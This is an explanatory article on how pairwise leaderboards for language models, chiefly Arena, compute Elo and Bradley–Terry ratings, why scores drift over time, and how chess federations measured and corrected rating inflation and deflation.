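# Rating drift and comparability over time in pairwise leaderboards for language models

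## How pairwise ratings are calculated and what makes them comparable

People often give language models tasks with no single right answer, such as drafting a letter or explaining a bug, so the answers can't be marked against an answer key. On a pairwise leaderboard, a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, compares two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The leaderboard uses thousands of these choices to calculate a score for each model, either a win rate or a rating on the kind of scale used in chess.

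Readers compare these scores both within one list and across years, for example when they treat the rise in the top score since 2023 as a measure of progress. Comparing across years assumes that equal scores from different years represent equal strength, although the models, prompts, voters and scoring rules have all changed. Rating drift is a change over time in the strength that a given score represents. It is called inflation if the score comes to represent less strength and deflation if it comes to represent more. Whether drift can happen, and how anyone would notice it, depends on how the scores are calculated.

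### One battle

The best-known pairwise leaderboard is Arena, a free public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists the four buttons the site had in 2023 and 2024: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, and later votes do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The procedure has changed little. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, the same two models answer follow-up prompts until the visitor votes, and the site then draws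 new ones.

Each such comparison is called a battle, and a vote that picks one of the two answers is a decisive vote. Voters choose between answers instead of marking each one out of ten because, as *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains, it is hard to get so many people to apply the same grading standard, and choosing the better of two answers doesn't require one. A single battle shows at most that one person preferred one model to another on one prompt. Everything else on the leaderboard is calculated by combining the battles.

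### Elo: updating after every game

Arena first borrowed that arithmetic from chess. In the site's launch post, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, wanted a method that could rank many models without data on every possible pair, and could place a newcomer after fairly few battles. They chose the Elo system. Let A and B be the ratings of two players. The expected score of the first player is

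E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

A win scores 1, a loss 0 and a draw one half, so where draws are impossible E is simply the chance of winning. Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula:

| Lead in points | Expected score | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 50 | 57% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a printed table that differs slightly from this curve. It gives the same 64% for a 100-point lead, but 92% for a 400-point lead.

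After each game the system compares the actual score S with the expected one and moves the rating by a fraction of the surprise:

new A = A + K × (S − E)

The constant K determines how much a rating changes after each result. A model rated 1200 has an expected score of 0.64 against one rated 1100. With K at 20, the value that FIDE uses for most established players, the favourite gains 20 × (1 − 0.64) = 7.2 points if it wins, and its opponent loses 7.2. The favourite loses 12.8 points if it is beaten and 2.8 if it draws. If it wins 64% of the time and loses the rest, its rating stays the same on average, because 64 wins at 7.2 points and 36 losses at 12.8 cancel out.

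These updates make the ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two models start at 1000 and win one battle each. The winner of the first battle ends at 999.4 and the other at 1000.6, because the second win was against a higher-rated opponent and so earned more points. The effect grows with thousands of battles and a larger K. Giving recent games more weight suits chess players, who improve and decline, but not a model version that never changes. LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, noticed considerable variability in its ratings and for a while averaged the results of 1,000 random reorderings of the votes. Its December post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), announced a different method.

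### Bradley–Terry: fitting all battles at once

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve as Elo, usually in natural logarithms. If two models have strengths a and b, then

P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Multiplying a strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, puts it on the Elo scale. Elo updates ratings after each game, while these strengths are estimated together by finding the set that makes the whole record of votes most probable. The order of the battles therefore does not affect the result.

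Suppose model X wins 64 of 100 battles against Y, and Y wins 64 of 100 against Z. The joint fit rates X 100 points above Y and Y 100 points above Z. X is therefore 200 points above Z, and the formula gives it a 76% chance of beating Z, although the two have never been compared. If they are then compared and X wins only 70% of the battles, no three ratings can reproduce all three results. The fit produces a compromise that depends partly on which pairs were compared most often. Chiang and colleagues address this by reweighting the votes so that pairs the site rarely showed count as much as pairs it showed often.

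In game-by-game Elo, a battle changes only the ratings of its two players, so a retired model keeps its last rating. In a joint fit, new votes can shift the score of a model that left the site long ago, because they revise the estimated strength of the opponents it once faced. The joint fit also needs battles that connect every model to every other, directly or through intermediaries, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) states as an assumption. A model that left Arena for good in 2023 cannot have met one released in 2026, so any rating gap between them is the sum of many smaller gaps measured at different times. This is a form of linking, which puts two periods on one scale through players common to both.

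The method also assumes that each model's strength stays constant. This is reasonable for a frozen model, meaning a dated snapshot or a published set of weights, but doubtful for a hosted product that its developer may change without notice. LMSYS therefore began listing dated versions of such products separately.

### Ties

Neither formula accounts for ties. The usual remedy, which LMSYS adopted along with the new method, is to count a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" the same way when they fit ratings to Arena's votes.

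The way a leaderboard counts ties affects the rating gaps between models. Suppose the better of two models wins 50 of 100 battles, loses 20 and ties 30. If each tie counts as half a win, it scores 65%, which corresponds to a lead of 108 points. If ties are excluded, it wins 71%, which corresponds to a lead of 159 points. Under the half-win convention, the two models would therefore appear to move closer together if ties became more common, even if decisive votes split as before.

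Ties are frequent enough that how they are scored matters. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 30–40% of battles in three Arena datasets ended in a tie. They also doubt that a tie means equal strength. When they left ties out of the rating updates, the ratings predicted battle outcomes better, by a relative 1–3%, even though the outcomes to be predicted still included ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts, but their likelihood was almost unrelated to how close the two models' ratings were. On this evidence, a tie reflects the prompt more than the models, and counting it as half a win for each model makes rating gaps smaller when prompts are easy. Half a win each remains the common practice, although Ameli and colleagues discuss older statistical models that give a tie its own probability, and extend them so that some pairs can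 tie more readily than others.

### The arbitrary zero point

Adding 300 to every rating on a leaderboard leaves the difference between any two models unchanged, so the expected scores and the fit to the votes also stay the same. The votes therefore determine the gaps between models but not the overall level of the scale, which someone has to choose.

Ameli and colleagues name the common choices: hold one model at a fixed value, or hold the average of all models at a fixed value. A model that serves the first purpose is an anchor, and all other scores are read relative to it. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* shows the usual recipe in one line:

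Elo = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × (strength − strength of the anchor)

The fixed rating given to an anchor model, such as 1000, is a convention. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes two pairwise tests run by the same company in late 2026. One holds GPT-5.5 at 1000 and the other holds DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so a 1300 on the first can't be compared with a 1300 on the second. Arena has also used an anchor, an open model from Mistral.

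The average rating of the pool, the set of models that a leaderboard rates against one another, can also set the zero point, even if no one states it. In game-by-game Elo, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so the average stays where the starting ratings put it. The nine scores in Arena's first table, from May 2023, average 999, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, is first with 1169. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking code, includes sample output fitted to votes from 2025, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 1124. Vicuna has the higher score but was not the better chatbot. The two scores aren't comparable because they have different zero points and no battle connects them.

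### Win rate against one reference model

Many automated benchmarks test each model against a single reference model instead of a pool of opponents. Every model answers the same fixed list of prompts, and an AI judge compares each answer with the reference model's. A model's score is its average result over the list, with a tie worth one half. AlpacaEval, with 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard, with 750 in its second version, both work this way.

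Economy explains the format's popularity. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, count the comparisons for 22 models on Arena-Hard: 16,500 per judge against one reference, but 173,250 if every model meets every other. (They call the reference model an "anchor", a word that on a rating scale means the model with the fixed score.)

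Turning a win rate w into a score gap takes the Elo formula in reverse:

lead over the reference = 400 × log10(w / (1 − w))

A win rate of 50% gives a lead of 0 points, and 64% gives 100. The lead grows faster as the win rate approaches 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 7 points, while going from 95% to 96% adds 41. At 100%, the lead has no finite value. FIDE's table has the same problem and assigns perfect scores a notional 800 points. Near the extremes, a few prompts can therefore change the implied gap substantially.

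A reference model that is much stronger or weaker than the others also makes many prompts uninformative. In the experiments of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so only the remaining third could be used to distinguish those models. Of all the references tested, o3 produced the ranking that agreed least with the full all-against-all ranking. Its rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.96 for the mid-strength Gemma 3 27B. The problem grows over time because a mid-strength reference falls towards the bottom of the ranking as stronger models arrive. The conversion also assumes that results against one opponent predict results against others. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, point out that AI judges' preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, but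 C over A), in which case changing the reference may change the models' order as well as their scores.

### Three senses of "comparable"

Scores can be comparable in three senses, each more demanding than the last. They can show the order of models at one date, a gap of a given size can mean the same thing at different dates, or a single score can mean the same thing at different dates.

The order of models at one date stays the same under almost any change that affects all models alike, such as a new zero point or a uniform stretching or shrinking of the gaps between ratings. Too few votes can make the order uncertain. Arena now shows, next to each rank, the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow, and treats two models as tied if these ranges overlap. A change that favours some models over others can change the order, such as a shift towards coding prompts or a judge that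 prefers a certain style. Kargi and Salinas report that on Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 has a win rate of 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, and falls from second place to eighth.

Rating gaps are more fragile than rank order. By construction, a 100-point lead always means an expected score of about 64% among the votes behind it, but how different two models must be to produce that score may change over time. If two frozen models are 400 points apart and one voter in five starts clicking at random, the better model's win rate falls from 91% to 83% and the gap shrinks to about 270 points, though neither model has changed. This is scale compression. Easier prompts or more ties would have a similar effect, and a more discerning judge would widen the gaps. No choice of anchor fixes this, because an anchor sets one point on the scale, not the size of a unit. Kargi and Salinas had eight AI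 judges decide battles from Arena and compared the resulting ratings with those from human votes. The judges put the models in nearly the human order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but their ratings differed from the human ones by 28 to 63 points on average, mostly because the judges' gaps were too wide.

A single score keeps its meaning only if the gaps between scores keep theirs and the zero point stays at the same strength. The zero point can shift when the anchor model is replaced or silently updated, or when stronger models join and raise the pool average. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, was designed to address this problem. According to its documentation, if the pool changes, a model rated 1200 today may not match one rated 1200 six months ago. The benchmark compares every candidate with the same 20 opponents, and its scores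 are meant to stay stable as long as the opponents, the judge model with its prompt and settings, and the aggregation method all stay fixed. A public site with human voters cannot keep its judges fixed because its voters change.

Even ratings published on a single day may compare models across dates, because a joint fit pools votes from many months. In 2023, LMSYS's new method rated the March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152, which gives the older model an expected score of 57% against the newer one. But the March version had left the site when the June version arrived, so the two had faced different voters and partly different opponents. LMSYS could not tell whether people preferred the March version, whether the voters and their prompts had changed over the summer, or whether the March version's rating was inflated because it had not faced newer models. LMSYS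 put the March version back online to match it directly against the June version, and after about 1,000 new votes the older model's results were still strong.

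## Three views on comparing scores from different years

For most pairs of models from different years, nobody has run a rematch like the one between the two GPT-4 versions. Readers have only the published scores, and they disagree about what they can conclude from them. Some think a fixed anchor is enough to make scores from different years comparable. Others think a rating compares a model only with its contemporaries. A third group thinks scores can stay comparable only while someone keeps checking them against models that have not changed.

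### A fixed anchor makes scores comparable

LMArena, which runs Arena, states this position most clearly. In July 2025 it released 140,000 conversations with their votes, and it explained in the accompanying post that it holds one open model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1114 each time it recalculates the leaderboard. LMArena writes that this fixes the scale across time periods, "making the scores comparable". It then used the anchored scores to study how voters' preferences had shifted, which makes sense only if a change in a score reflects something other than a change of scale.

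The idea is more plausible for language models than it was for chess. A measuring scale needs a unit and a fixed point. On a rating scale the expected score supplies the unit, but the fixed point is harder to find. Arpad Elo, the physicist who designed the chess rating system, observed in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978) that thermometers have reproducible fixed points, such as the freezing point of water, and that scales for weight had a standard kilogram stored at Sèvres. Chess ratings, like the Richter scale, had neither. A chess player can't be stored unchanged as a standard, but anyone can store a copy of Mixtral because its developer published the weights.

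Chess players also change in strength as they age. Elo combined the careers of leading masters into one curve and found that they peaked at about 36, some 120 points above their level at 21 and at 63. A frozen model's strength, by contrast, stays the same over time.

When Arena switched to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, it named two differences from chess. Most language models are frozen, and the site holds the complete record of every battle, so votes from 2023 and 2026 can enter the same calculation. On this view, a reader can compare an old model with a new one using only the latest list, because both are scored relative to the same anchor and frozen models connect them.

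Arena also compares scores across lists. In April 2026 it released the full history of its published leaderboards as a public dataset. As an example of how to use the data, Arena averaged the top five scores on the text leaderboard at each date since May 2023, and presented the rise from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500 as progress. If those scores are all on one scale, the gain is large, since a lead of 450 points means odds of winning of about 13 to 1, and a lead of 500 means about 18 to 1. The earliest lists predate Mixtral's release in December 2023, so the comparison also depends on Arena having kept its zero point in place when it adopted Mixtral as the anchor.

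### A rating compares only contemporaries

Chess players have long heard the opposite advice. According to CNRS News' *How should chess players be rated*, inflation and drift make it impossible to use ratings to compare competitors from different eras, and the calculation ignores the quality of the moves. Ratings based on battles between language models have the same limitation, since each vote records only a preference. If every model in a pool improved equally, the votes and ratings could stay the same.

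People who hold this view often cite Elo himself. In a 1962 magazine article, quoted at length in ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* (2003), he wrote that ratings provide "merely a comparison of performances, no more and no less". He likened rating a player to measuring a cork that bobs on rough water with a yardstick that sways on a rope in the wind, because the player's opponents fluctuate as much as the player does. In *1982 Badger Chess Interview with Arpad Elo* (Babcock, 1982), he was asked about his list of the greatest players in history and answered, "You can't compare a Morphy of 1857 to a player of 1957." (Paul Morphy was the outstanding master of the 1850s.) Elo explained that the player of 1957 could build on far more accumulated knowledge, so each master had to be considered in relation to the players of his own time.

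The 1982 objection is more about fairness than arithmetic. In the book, Elo made the same point about Adolf Anderssen, a leading master of the 1860s. Anderssen would be at a huge disadvantage against a modern master because he would not know a century of opening analysis. Elo thought that marking him down for this would be like marking Galileo down for not knowing gravitational theory. The objection has little force for language models. If a 2026 model beats a 2023 model because its developers had better data and methods, readers want to measure that progress.

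Elo also rated about 100 masters across more than a century, which the quotations seem to rule out. For each half-decade he compiled a table of all their results against one another, with about 20 players in the early years and over 70 by the 1950s, and calculated ratings that were consistent within the period. He then linked the periods through players who appeared in several of them. This was possible because a master typically competed for 25 years or more and performed at a stable level for ten to fifteen of them. Elo compared the method to surveying two mountain peaks that are out of sight of each other by way of the ground between them. He put Bobby Fischer in 1972 about 100 points above Morphy in 1859, but admitted that one could inflate or deflate any one decade's ratings somewhat before the inconsistencies showed.

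He checked the ratings against the results of 114 long matches, and in all but nine the score fell within one standard deviation of the prediction. But these matches test only the rating gap between people playing at the same time, so the predictions would have been just as accurate if the whole scale had shifted between generations.

There is some reason to think that it did slip. In Elo's samples of leading players, the average rating rose by only 90 points between 1860 and 1960, which seems too little given the huge disadvantage he expected Anderssen to face. The players whose careers linked the periods may explain this. Elo himself noted that masters had to keep learning throughout their careers to remain competitive. A player who holds the same rating for fifteen years while everyone else is learning has improved, and comparing periods through a chain of such players hides whatever improvement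 they all share. Frozen models learn nothing after release, so a defender of the anchor can accept everything Elo said about Morphy and still deny that it applies to Arena.

This disagreement became public in May 2026, when the developer mayerwin presented a chart built from Arena's published history in *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a post on the forum Hacker News. The chart had one curve for each major AI lab, which followed the lab's highest-rated flagship model over time. According to the chart's own page, also titled *Arena AI Model ELO History*, it is meant to expose hidden "nerfing", in which a lab quietly makes a model worse after launch, for instance by running it at lower numerical precision to save computing costs. A downward slope between two releases was supposed to reveal this.

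A commenter called eis objected that a score can slope downward like this without anyone tampering with the model. New models are better on average than old ones, so an existing model meets stronger and stronger opponents. Eis considered it mathematically guaranteed that the model's score would fall even if the model never changed, and compared reading the fall as nerfing to giving a model harder and harder problems and blaming it for the lower marks. Eis recommended using a fixed set of tests instead, or comparing the raw results between the same two models over time. Another commenter, underyx, also attributed the slopes to new models, which make all earlier models lose more often.

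The reply was that losing more often does not by itself lower a rating. A model rated 1300 should score 64% against an opponent rated 1200 and 36% against one rated 1400. If it starts to meet the stronger opponent more often and scores 36% in those battles, its overall win rate falls but its rating stays at 1300. As an example, a commenter called TekMol noted that the other curves on the chart did not drop when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in June 2025.

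Who is right depends partly on the zero point. The commenter whiplash451 pointed out that old scores stay the same if the anchor is one fixed model, and fall if the site keeps switching to a better one. They also fall if the site has no anchor and keeps the pool average constant. Suppose four models have ratings of 900, 1000, 1000 and 1100, with the average held at 1000. A newcomer 300 points stronger than the best of them would enter at 1400 and raise the average to 1080, so all five scores would have to drop by 80 points. A fixed anchor prevents this drop. The commenter bitshiftfaced knew about the Mixtral anchor but still expected that another month of votes with newer models could lower an unchanged model's estimated strength. That can happen if results against the newcomers do not follow the Bradley–Terry curve, which can only be checked with data.

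Mayerwin conceded that the chart had this limitation and mentioned another. If all models became worse at the same pace, the curves would not show the decline.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue for the same conclusion, but their argument is based on changes in the prompts rather than the opponents. Once Arena stops showing a model to voters, they write, its "historical pairwise comparisons cease to represent present-day performance", because users have moved on to other tasks. In their example, Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis. One can infer that Tom would beat Ronald at chess, but not who would win at tennis. Similarly, battles over the prompts of 2023 provide little evidence of how a retired model would do on the prompts of 2026. A model that is good at code would gain as coding prompts became more common, but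 only if it were still taking part. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, retiring one model during such a shift was enough to change the ranking.

Arena therefore has nearly the opposite problem from chess, where the players change but the game doesn't. Many of Arena's models stay the same, but the conditions under which they are compared change, and storing a model's weights does not prevent that.

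### Comparability needs upkeep

Singh and colleagues think the Bradley–Terry model would probably remain reliable if every language model kept taking part, because voters would judge them all on the same changing mix of prompts. Keeping every old model in circulation would waste many votes, but keeping a few might be enough. This is the central idea behind the view that scores can stay comparable as long as someone maintains them.

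Elo held this view as an administrator, despite what he said about Morphy. In the book, he described calculating and publishing ratings as easier than ensuring that a given rating represented essentially the same level of skill from one decade to the next. He compared this task to managing a currency and recommended regular surveys of the rating pool. One simple method was to check whether the average rating of well-established players between 25 and 40 years old rose or fell from year to year.

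Frozen models should serve this purpose better than chess players in their prime, whose strength still changes slowly. In the dispute over mayerwin's chart, the commenter patall remarked that it would be strange for a model with published weights to get worse, and that if its score fell anyway, the cause would have to be the ranking. Such a model can therefore act as a control for the others.

Chen and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. They advise leaderboards to keep a set of unchanging items in the battles, use it to estimate how verdicts shift between periods, and publish results both with and without the correction. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of battles between frozen models one year and in 20% the next. If the rate for battles involving a hosted model rises from 12% to 16% over the same time, it has risen one point less than the rate for the frozen models, so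 there is no sign that the hosted model got worse. Without the frozen models for comparison, the four-point increase would look like a decline in quality.

They also describe a stricter version, in which voters judge the same saved answers to the same saved prompts every year. A frozen model still answers whatever people ask that year, so a change in its results may come from the prompts or from the voters. With the prompts and answers fixed, any change in the verdicts would have to come from the voters or from how the site presents the answers.

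Chen and colleagues propose correcting absolute verdicts such as "both are bad", because those drifted in their data, while choices between two answers showed no trend in 2024. Those choices determine most of the ranking, and on them Chen and colleagues are closer to the defenders of the anchor than their advice might suggest. They also don't want to remove all drift. If people now need more from a model than they did in 2023, a measure of current satisfaction should show it, and a leaderboard that published only corrected figures would hide it.

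The same reasoning applies to ratings as to rejection rates. Suppose two frozen models are 200 points apart when rated on one year's votes alone, and 150 points apart when rated on the next year's. The gap has shrunk by a quarter although neither model has changed, so a 150-point gap in the second year should count as roughly 200 points on the first year's scale. If the gaps between three or four frozen models all shrink by the same proportion, this correction is fairly safe. If only one model's rating shifts relative to the others, the prompts have probably drifted towards or away from its strengths, and no single correction will make the two years' ratings comparable.

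A single anchor cannot reveal any of this, and it keeps its score even if voters have not seen it for a year. A reference has to keep appearing in new battles, which uses votes that could have gone to new models. References also become less informative as stronger models arrive, so the leaderboard would need to introduce newer ones while the old ones were still useful, and run both for a time so that the results overlap.

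### Four questions of fact

Much of the disagreement is about questions that data can answer. The first is whether the scores of unchanged models stay the same as Arena's pool changes. Arena adds models quickly (its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists additions on three consecutive days in October 2026) and also retires them. If the scores stay the same, eis was wrong about Arena and the anchor does most of what LMArena says it does. If they change, it matters whether they all change by the same amount, which would preserve the gaps, or whether some models fall relative to others even though the models themselves are the same.

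The problem is different for automated benchmarks, because their operators replace the reference model or the AI judge outright. A 60% win rate against an old reference is not equivalent to a 60% win rate against a new one. People disagree about whether a formula can convert one into the other or the operator has to run the old models again.

The prompts and the voting rules change too, sometimes gradually and sometimes on the day a new interface goes live. In the post describing the Mixtral anchor, LMArena acknowledged that several factors besides users' preferences influence the scores. An anchor corrects for a change only if the change moves every model's score by the same number of points. How well anchored scores can be compared across years therefore depends on how often real changes affect all models equally, and on how many points the effects differ by when they don't.

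Finally, voters could become harder to please but still prefer the same answer in any pair, and ratings based on decisive votes would then remain comparable. They could also become better or worse at telling good answers from slightly less good ones, which would change the rating gaps between unchanged models.

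## How chess ratings drifted and how the drift was measured

Chess federations have faced the same questions for half a century and have far more data. According to Ghita's *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, FIDE's first list, from 1971, had 592 players, all rated above 2200. By December 2025 the list had 528,064 players. Ratings drifted over that time, and statisticians traced much of the drift to particular rules.

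### How points enter and leave a pool

A game between two players with the same K only moves points from one to the other. The pool's total changes when someone joins or leaves, or when a special rule creates or destroys points:

change in total = ratings of those who join − ratings of those who leave + points created by rules

Suppose a pool consists of 60 adults, all correctly rated at 1700. A junior joins at 1400, also correctly, and over several years reaches the strength of a 2000 player. The junior gains about 590 points from the adults, who lose about 10 points each on average although they play as well as ever. The junior is then rated about 1990 and the adults about 1690, and the 300-point gap matches the real difference in strength. If the junior stops playing, the points gained leave the pool permanently. After ten such juniors, one after another, this deflation would have lowered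 the adults' ratings to about 1610.

Other players have the opposite effect on the total. Someone who joins at 1600, loses steadily and quits at 1400 leaves 200 points behind for the others. Rating floors, which stop a rating from falling below a set value, also add points. If a player at the floor loses to an equal opponent and K is 20, the opponent gains 10 points and nobody loses any. Some federations also award bonus points for exceptional results. But active players usually improve after their first rated games, so ratings more naturally tend to deflate. Elo's 1978 book has separate sections on managing and controlling deflation.

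FIDE counters deflation by giving juniors a K of 40, while most adults have 20 and players who have reached 2400 have 10. A junior who rises from 1400 to 2000 then takes only about 300 points from adults with a K of 20, and the rule creates the other 300. But most juniors play many of their games against other juniors, and two improving juniors with the same K only swap points, so their games add nothing to the pool (Sonas, 2024, *Compression and Calculation Improvements*). Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, considers this the biggest weakness of the current rules. Since 1976, Chess Scotland has addressed the problem by adding points to a junior's rating before calculating the opponent's expected score, so two equally rated juniors who draw both gain.

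### Deflation in the United States

The US Chess Federation, which has its own player pool and many young members, met this problem early. Boylston Chess Club's *Ratings and depression* (2008) relays an estimate by Mark Glickman, a statistician who has long worked on the federation's rating rules, that most players below master level would have been rated about 100 points higher in 1998 for the same play. Glickman attributed this deflation to children who improved faster than the system could raise their ratings. The estimate is second-hand and comes without a method, but the explanation is the same as in the example of the 60 adults.

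The federation responded by raising ratings faster after exceptional results. A report by its ratings committee (Glickman, Camaratta and colleagues) gives the example of a player rated 1300 who scores three wins and a draw against opponents rated 1250, 1400, 1500 and 1550. The Elo formula predicts 1.36 points from these games, so under the old rules, with K at 32, a score of 3.5 raised the rating by 68, to 1368. The new rules raised it to 1434. The opponents don't lose the additional 66 points, because the system calculates their rating changes separately.

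Bonus points meant to counter deflation need continual adjustment, because they cause inflation if they are too generous. The committee recommended marketing the new system's "anti-deflationary aspects", and it was still adjusting the bonuses decades later. Glickman's index page, *US Chess Ratings*, records that the July 2025 revision lowered the threshold for bonus points, so more results qualify. The federation also monitors average ratings for signs of drift, according to the blog post *Chess ratings*.

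### The dispute over inflation at the top

At the top of FIDE's list, most players worried that ratings were inflating. Anatoly Karpov led the list in 1981 with 2695. About thirty years later, 45 players had ratings of 2700 or more, and some of them had never been invited to an elite tournament.

Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, distinguish two meanings of rating inflation. If a 2700 rating marks a world championship contender, ratings have inflated by definition, because the 45 players rated that high can't all be contenders. If it marks a level of skill, ratings have inflated only if today's 2700 players are weaker than Karpov was. The second meaning is the relevant one for anyone who uses ratings to measure progress.

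Rating lists can't show whether ratings have inflated. Regan and colleagues found that the number of players rated 2203 or higher had followed a logistic curve, the S-shaped path of a population growing towards a limit, and they saw no need to assume inflation. Their curve levelled off at about 22,250 players, and the count was already close to 21,000, so they expected little further growth.

Sonas (2023), in an earlier report also called *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, found that every January list since 2010 had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or above. Sonas interpreted this flat count as a sign of rating deflation. The number of lower-rated players had grown enormously over the same years, and it seemed implausible that almost none of the newcomers had become masters. On this reading, thousands of them did reach the strength that once earned a 2200 rating, but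 players of that strength were now rated lower.

The grandmaster Michal Krasenkow objected to Sonas's proposals partly because the number of new grandmasters per year had hardly changed. Sonas confirmed that it averaged 54.5 in both 2002–2005 and 2016–2019, but pointed out that the number of players rated 2000–2399 had grown from 44,000 to 66,000 between 2004 and 2019. A steady number of new grandmasters is consistent with few people improving on a stable scale, but also with many improving while the scale deflates. The number of masters has also fallen every year since 2018. Logistic growth can't produce such a fall, so deflation is the better explanation, although ageing and retirement could contribute.

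### Judging the moves instead of the results

Chess game records preserve every move, so a computer program today can grade the play in a game from 1976 without using the result or the players' ratings. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used this method to test for rating drift.

The study used over 6,000 games from 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009. Both players in each game had ratings close to the same round number, such as 2500, usually within ten points of it. It excluded the first eight moves of each game, repetitions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. For every remaining position, the program Rybka 3 searched 13 half-moves ahead and gave up to 50 possible moves a value in pawns.

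Averaging the players' errors would have been simpler, but a sharp position invites bigger errors than a quiet one. Regan and Haworth therefore modelled the probability of each available move. Let δ be how much worse a move is than the best one, on a scale that shrinks differences when one side is already well ahead. Then

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

p = p₀^(1/y)

where p₀ is the probability of the best move and the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1. The two constants describe the player. A smaller s means that the player notices smaller differences between moves, and a larger c means fewer serious mistakes. In a position with only two moves, half a pawn apart on this scale, the values fitted to 2500 players give a 17% chance of choosing the worse one. The values for 1600 players give about 24%.

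Regan and colleagues later turned these fits into a single number on the Elo scale. They calculated the average error e, in pawns per move, that a player with the fitted s and c would make on one common set of positions, and converted it with a straight line:

intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15,413 × e

An expected error of 0.069 pawns therefore corresponds to a rating of about 2508. They fitted this line only to games from 2006–2009. If ratings had inflated since the 1970s, older games would have had higher intrinsic ratings than recent games between players with the same official rating.

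| Official rating | Intrinsic, 1976–79 | Intrinsic, 1991–94 | Intrinsic, 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

The upper two rows suggest about 20 points of inflation over thirty years, and the lower two suggest 30 to 50 points of deflation. Only the first three digits of each value are meaningful, so neither result is strong evidence of drift. Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been "little or no" inflation. In a simpler check that supported this conclusion, Regan and colleagues plotted the average error in top tournaments by year. Tournaments with the same average rating did not become more error-prone, and above 2650 the errors declined somewhat after 1990.

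These results are good evidence against large inflation among masters, but they have limits. At the depth used, Rybka probably played at about a 2650–2700 level, no stronger than the best players it graded. The method counts a move the same whether the player found it at the board or learned it from a database, which is right for measuring quality of play but not talent. It may also underrate players who set their opponents difficult problems. The ratings are noisy for individuals, so only large collections of games can reveal drift. Karpov's intrinsic rating, for example, was 2569 at the Linares tournament of 1993 and 2917 a year later.

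Intrinsic ratings also reveal differences in move quality that linking ratings through players' careers can hide. Elo's linked ratings put Paul Morphy only about 100 points below Bobby Fischer, and Sonas's historical ratings put him well above 2700, but Morphy's 59 most important games have an intrinsic rating of 2344. Regan (2023) explains in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* that Sonas's ratings measure how far Morphy stood above his contemporaries, while the intrinsic rating measures his moves by today's standards.

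### Ratings that spread too far apart

The games from the 1970s covered only ratings from 2300 to 2600, because FIDE did not yet rate weaker players. FIDE then lowered its minimum rating in stages, reaching 1000 at the end of 2012. Most of the later problems arose among these newly rated players. In *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024), Regan said that ratings below 2000 had become inaccurate even before the pandemic interrupted play.

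Sonas found the problem by comparing actual scores with the scores that rating gaps predict, which doesn't require grading any moves. Over the five years before 2024, players with a 200-point lead scored 68% on average, although FIDE's table predicts 76%. A score of 68% corresponds to a lead of about 130 points. The shortfall existed in 2008 and had grown since. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against opponents near 1400, although the table predicts 8%.

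The ratings therefore exaggerated the differences between players. A player rated 1600 scored better than predicted against stronger opponents and worse against weaker ones, so a rating point represented a smaller difference in strength than before. Describing a whole group as overrated or underrated would not have captured this change.

Bartlomiej Macieja, a grandmaster and one of Regan's co-authors, objected that favourites might fall short because ratings lag behind changes in strength, since low-rated players are often improving juniors and high-rated ones are often past their best. Sonas responded by repeating the test using only 2022–2023 games in which both players were between 20 and 38, the ages at which players had performed closest to their ratings. The lower-rated players in neighbouring groups were rated nearly 200 points below their opponents and should have scored 25–26%, but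 they scored 34%, which corresponds to a gap of 117 points. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, real differences were therefore only about 60% as large as published ones.

The restriction to stable ages resolves most of the objection, although Sonas had to use ratings to decide which ages were stable. In a deflating pool, a player of constant strength slowly loses points, so players' ratings start to fall before their play gets worse. Sonas found that the average player's rating now peaks at 29, whereas Elo had put peak performance at about 36. Deflation could explain some of the difference.

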